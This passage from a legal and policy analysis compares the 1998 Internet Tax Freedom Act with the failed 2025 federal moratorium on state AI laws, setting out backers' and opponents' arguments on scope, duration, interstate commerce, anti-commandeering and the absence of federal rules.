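CCIA projects what a tax would have done from how customers respond to prices. A more direct way to find out whether the Act raised internet use would be to compare states that taxed access with states that could not. This is possible because the grandfather clause let some states keep taxing for more than two decades. Researchers could also compare internet use before and after 2020 in the states that had to stop taxing that year. They would need to separate the effect of the tax from differences in income, age and population density, which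 also influence who goes online. With a tax of a dollar or two a month, the effect could be hard to detect.

Applying CCIA's method to AI would mean finding a new way to do its first step, estimating how much a law adds to the price. An economist can work this out roughly for a tax from its rate, but a rule that developers must write a safety plan has no rate. The rule's cost depends on what the plan must contain and how many customers share the expense, and it might not be passed on to customers at all. No single percentage could represent the cost of both SB 1047's safety plans and the customer notices that Utah requires.

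A safety rule might make people more willing to use AI, whereas a tax on internet access gives nobody a reason to want the service more. Kraus suggests that some direct constraints on AI companies could increase public trust and adoption. An economist would have to estimate that gain and weigh it against the rule's cost.

The later steps of the calculation, which do not depend on what the states did, transfer more easily to AI. Economists can study how the use of AI affects output, although they would need new estimates to replace those for broadband. The 17% rate for federal revenue would apply to growth from any source.

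CCIA also estimates that AI could bring up to $269 billion in federal fiscal benefits over a decade, provided that regulations are consistent across jurisdictions and do not discriminate against generative AI. To show how much a moratorium would add, CCIA would also need to estimate the benefits if states kept their laws, and subtract that amount from the first estimate.

### After the Senate vote

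Cruz kept using the comparison after the moratorium failed. In September 2025, he wrote in *Will AI's Future be American?* that the country had "a playbook that works", which included the decision to preempt state taxes on the internet. He was promoting his SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations that affect their AI work, renewable for up to ten years in total. The bill would not suspend any state law, so it has more in common with Clinton's directive to federal agencies than with the 1998 Act. Cruz dealt with the states separately, in a broader AI framework. Preventing a patchwork of regulation was one of its five aims, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*.

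Thierer changed his argument more. In testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee that September, Thierer (2025) said that Congress could try a moratorium again or override particular kinds of state law. Under the second option, which he described in detail, Congress would bar states from regulating frontier models and have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee the models' safety. Congress would also stop states from requiring audits and impact assessments for algorithmic bias, but states could still use their general laws against harmful uses of AI.

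In his testimony, he now cited the 1998 Act as one of several precedents, alongside federal laws on airlines, railroads and medical devices. The medical device law bars states from setting requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Such a law needs federal requirements to refer to, and the 2025 moratorium had none.

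## Why opponents said the precedent does not fit

Opponents of the moratorium mostly accepted the 1998 Act as a reasonable law, but thought it too small to justify what the House had passed. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, made the most detailed comparison five days after the House vote, in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (2025). She argued that the two measures differed in scope, length and connection to interstate commerce. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) added that the moratorium offered the public no federal protections in return.

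### Lost revenue and unprevented harm

A state that cannot tax internet access can try to raise the lost revenue in other ways, but when a state cannot enforce a safety rule, the harm falls on the people the rule would have protected. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, warned in a release from the Senate Commerce Committee that the public would spend ten years "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech".

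Backers replied that existing law would still protect people. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer listed consumer protection, civil rights, product defect and common law remedies. He quoted 2024 advice from the Massachusetts attorney general's office that such state laws apply to AI as they would in any other context.

This reply is weaker for laws that try to prevent harm. Suppose an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants and unfairly marks down older ones. A rejected applicant can sue the employer under ordinary discrimination law, but may never suspect the program. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) note in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that suing the software's supplier is harder. Colorado's AI Act gives both the supplier and the employer duties before anyone uses the program.

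The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to check their products beforehand, so existing law prevents some harm. It works less well when victims cannot tell what happened to them, or when the damage would exceed what the company could pay, as in the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

Companies also dispute how far existing law applies to AI. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* describes lawsuits over suicides and violence linked to chatbots. The developers argue that product liability law does not apply because a chatbot is a service. They also argue that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to chatbots for therapy. If courts accept those defenses, existing law will protect people less than Thierer's list suggests.

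In his May 2025 testimony, Thierer cited a second precedent, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. It is closer to AI regulation than the tax moratorium is, because it limited safety rules. The act barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for eight years from issuing most rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft, so that companies could try different designs. Congress has extended the ban repeatedly, most recently in 2024, until January 1, 2028.

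The spaceflight law kept protections that the AI moratorium lacked. The FAA could regulate launches for the safety of people on the ground, and write rules to protect those on board in response to a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. Operators had to warn passengers of the risks and get their written consent, whereas job applicants often do not know that software is screening them. The spaceflight law also restrained a federal agency, while the moratorium would have restrained only the states.

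### One tax against every kind of rule

Goodman argued that the 1998 Act restricted only taxes, while the moratorium would cover nearly all regulation of AI and automated decisions. She thought the House definitions might cover even a city's data-based rules for choosing which buildings to inspect first.

Frazier and Thierer (2025) conceded in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that the definitions were broad and that the House text never defined "regulating". They expected courts to read any ambiguity in the states' favor, under a principle that Congress must be clear when it overrides traditional state powers. But they acknowledged that lawyers disagree about whether the principle applies when a statute expressly overrides state law.

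The two measures also set different tests of equal treatment. The 1998 Act compares an online sale with a similar offline sale. The House text compares AI with non-AI systems that perform comparable functions. A state law that treated the two kinds of system equally would still have been blocked unless its primary purpose was to promote AI. The table applies both measures to four state laws that carry only civil penalties.

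| State law | Under the 1998 Act | Under the House text |
|---|---|---|
| General ban on fraud | Unaffected | Probably enforceable, if courts agreed that it does not "regulate" AI |
| Special tax on AI services sold online | Barred if similar offline services are taxed less | Blocked |
| Colorado-style duty to prevent discrimination by hiring software | Unaffected | Blocked |
| Duty to test large AI models for safety | Unaffected | Blocked |

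The fraud law would not have qualified for the House exception because its purpose is not to promote AI. Frazier and Thierer missed this because they presented the conditions as separate exceptions, any one of which would save a law. In *The AI Moratorium Could Gut State Tax Revenues*, Brody (2025) found the same problem in the Senate version, which also lacked the House's exception for criminal laws. On June 25, Cruz's office added "or" between the Senate's exception clauses. This appeared to Brody to let states enforce general laws, including tax and criminal laws, against AI companies.

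A special AI tax might add $1 to a $20 chatbot subscription but not apply to other software. The House text would have blocked it because comparable software was untaxed. Under the 1998 Act, a court would look for a similar service sold offline. Even a law about one kind of tax can therefore leave important questions to the courts, which disagree about what counts as similar. In August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court, an administrative body, struck down the state's tax on digital advertising, partly because it found digital and non-digital advertising similar. A California appeals court had allowed a tax on streaming but not DVD rentals, reasoning that the two were delivered differently. TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Ad Tax on Constitutional and ITFA Grounds* (2026) notes that Maryland's test would seemingly reverse the California result.

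Brody feared that the moratorium would also cover ordinary taxes, such as property tax on data centers and sales tax on online purchases. A property tax does not obviously regulate AI, so his reading may be too broad, but companies could have used it to challenge their tax bills. The 1998 Act leaves more room for such taxes because it expressly preserves other valid state tax laws. The Multistate Tax Commission (2026), an agency of state tax authorities, explains in a July draft paper that "simply taxing digital products does not in itself implicate" the Act.

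For the hiring duty, Frazier and Thierer suggested that states write laws that do not single out AI. For example, a state could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision systems that lenders use, rather than pass a law on AI discrimination in lending. The House text would probably have blocked such a law, because it barred states from regulating automated decision systems as well as AI. Thierer had welcomed the moratorium's limits on "backdoor AI regulation" through rules on such systems.

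Just Security found a similar problem in a March 2026 White House proposal, which would preserve "generally applicable" state laws. Some states require employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias. A court could consider such a rule general because of the ban on discrimination behind it, or specific to AI because of its wording.

The safety-testing duty has no obvious equivalent outside AI. A state can charge the same tax on a book whether it is bought online or in a shop, but no older software has functions comparable to those of a large general-purpose model. As with election deepfakes, a state could have kept either the hiring duty or the testing duty by making violations a crime.

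### Three years and ten

Goodman thought three years was a plausible time to learn about a technology, but called ten years "virtually forever in AI time". Alvarez pointed out that ten years earlier there had been no large language models and no transformers, the type of neural network most of them use. A legislature that passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2015 could not have known that the ban would cover these models.

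Frazier and Thierer answered that Congress could still pass AI laws and federal agencies could still issue rules at any time during the ten years. But if Congress could not agree, a ten-year ban would continue after a three-year ban had expired. The shorter term therefore gives supporters of the ban more reason to negotiate over what comes next.

Congress kept renewing the 1998 Act's three-year ban and made it permanent in 2016, which weakens the contrast with the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Alvarez credited the Act with a "sunset provision", but the ban has had no end date since 2016. Backers of the moratorium can argue that members of both parties chose to keep the ban after years of experience with it. Opponents can reply that the ban was meant to protect a young industry but stayed in place after the industry matured. The TaxProf Blog post, which is critical of the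 Act, says it has outlived its usefulness.

Congress corrected the Internet Tax Freedom Act when it renewed it in 2004 and 2007. The AI moratorium would have run for a single ten-year term, so Congress would not have had to vote on it again until 2035.

### Interstate commerce

Congress relied on its power over interstate commerce to limit state taxes on the internet. Goodman saw a strong case for treating taxable internet transactions as inherently interstate, but not for treating many uses of AI that way. Her example was a Tennessee law on educational AI that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools.

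Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* disagreed, calling AI "plainly interstate commerce". A better answer to the school example is *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), a commerce power case cited in *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*, an article on preemption and state AI laws. The Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because growing it could affect the national market. Selling software to schools is more clearly commercial. The House text also covered only AI that had entered interstate commerce, so Tennessee might have argued that the moratorium did not cover a purely local product.

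The example does little to distinguish the two measures, because the 1998 Act also covered local sales, such as a Tennessee household buying access from a Tennessee internet provider.

Goodman's stronger example was a Texas bill requiring state agencies to tell people when they were dealing with AI. Texas passed such a requirement that June. Alvarez similarly objected that the moratorium would stop legislatures from setting rules on how their own judges use AI to draft opinions. These laws govern how a state runs its own institutions, which the 1998 Act's ban on taxes did not restrict.

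### No federal rules to take over

*Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee paper, objected that the moratorium would replace state and local laws "with nothing". Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress overrides state law on a new technology, it usually supplies a federal rule, even if that rule is weaker. For example, after Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect, Congress overrode it within a month and created a much weaker national labeling standard.

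Frazier and Thierer correctly replied that Congress did not create a replacement tax in 1998. It relied on existing law to deal with any problems. But nobody needs a replacement for a tax on internet access, because customers keep the money. The precedent shows that Congress can suspend one kind of state law without writing a substitute, but it gives little reason to think people would be equally safe without rules on hiring software or dangerous models.

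Goodman was willing to consider a short moratorium in well-defined areas if the federal government was ready to regulate, but she did not think it was. A draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, with a three-year moratorium covering AI development, came closer to those terms. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

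### *Murphy v. NCAA*

Some opponents argued that the Constitution forbade the moratorium. They relied on *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*, a 2018 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal provision that barred states from authorizing sports betting but did not itself make betting illegal. The Court applied the anti-commandeering rule, which forbids Congress to order state legislatures to pass laws or to refrain from passing them. Congress can still override state law by regulating private parties or giving them rights.

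The same reasoning could threaten the 1998 Act. Its central ban, quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court Strengthens Arguments That Federal Law Protects Electronic Commerce*, begins "No State or political subdivision thereof may impose". That wording also addresses states, and the ban does not replace state taxes with a federal one. Daniel Hemel, a law professor, argued in 2018 that *Murphy* appeared to have invalidated many federal limits on state taxes, according to an excerpt in the Benton Institute's *Justice Alito, State Tax Hero?*. Goodman reasoned that if even a narrow tax ban was doubtful, a ban on most AI regulation was more doubtful.

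Jared Riggs, a Yale law student, disagreed in *Moratoria After Murphy*, pointing out that the Court had warned against relying on how Congress phrases a law. The Airline Deregulation Act also tells states what they may not do, but the Court approved it because it gives airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. In Riggs's view, an AI moratorium could give people and companies a similar right, and the 1998 Act can be read as giving them a right not to pay certain taxes.

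Riggs also rejected the argument that Congress must regulate private parties itself before it can override state law. The Civil Rights Act of 1866, he noted, gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts without setting up a scheme for making or enforcing them. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the case law as requiring a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. Riggs has the better argument on this point, because *Murphy* allows laws that only confer rights. Still, he thought a broad moratorium without federal rules would be a bad idea.

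The hardest case for Riggs is a moratorium that blocks new state laws but leaves old ones in force, because people in different states then have different rights. He answered that everyone would still have the same right to be free of laws passed after a certain date. The House text avoided the problem by suspending old and new laws alike, but the 1998 Act had a grandfather clause that let Texas tax internet access while most other states could not.

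The Maryland Tax Court considered the anti-commandeering argument in 2026 and still applied the 1998 Act. A TaxProf Blog post said the argument deserved more analysis and predicted that Maryland would appeal. If higher courts accept the argument, they will weaken both the precedent and any moratorium modeled on it. The Senate's version was less vulnerable to this argument because it attached a condition to federal money, but states could still have argued that the threat to their broadband funds left them no real choice.

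### Wyden, Cox and the costs of a light touch

Ron Wyden, who wrote the 1998 Act with Christopher Cox, voted with 98 other senators to remove the moratorium. The vote alone is weak evidence of his view of the comparison, because Cruz voted the same way. In December 2025, Wyden backed a bill to stop the Trump administration from spending federal money on its order against state AI laws (Axios, *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order*, 2025), which is better evidence that he wanted states to remain free to regulate AI. Neither he nor Cox appears to have commented publicly on whether the moratorium resembled their Act.

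Goodman also questioned the success that backers wanted to repeat. She thought federal restraint toward internet technology had probably harmed competition, innovation and social welfare, especially after mobile devices spread. She also thought regulation can help a new technology by giving customers confidence in it, and she credited rules with speeding the spread of cars and medicines. Frazier and Thierer held that the internet had flourished because Congress did not try to solve every imaginable problem in advance, and because innovators faced no special regulator in Washington or the states.

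Goodman did not estimate the costs of this restraint. Her criticism applies more to Cruz's broader account of internet policy than to the 1998 Act, which restricted only taxes.
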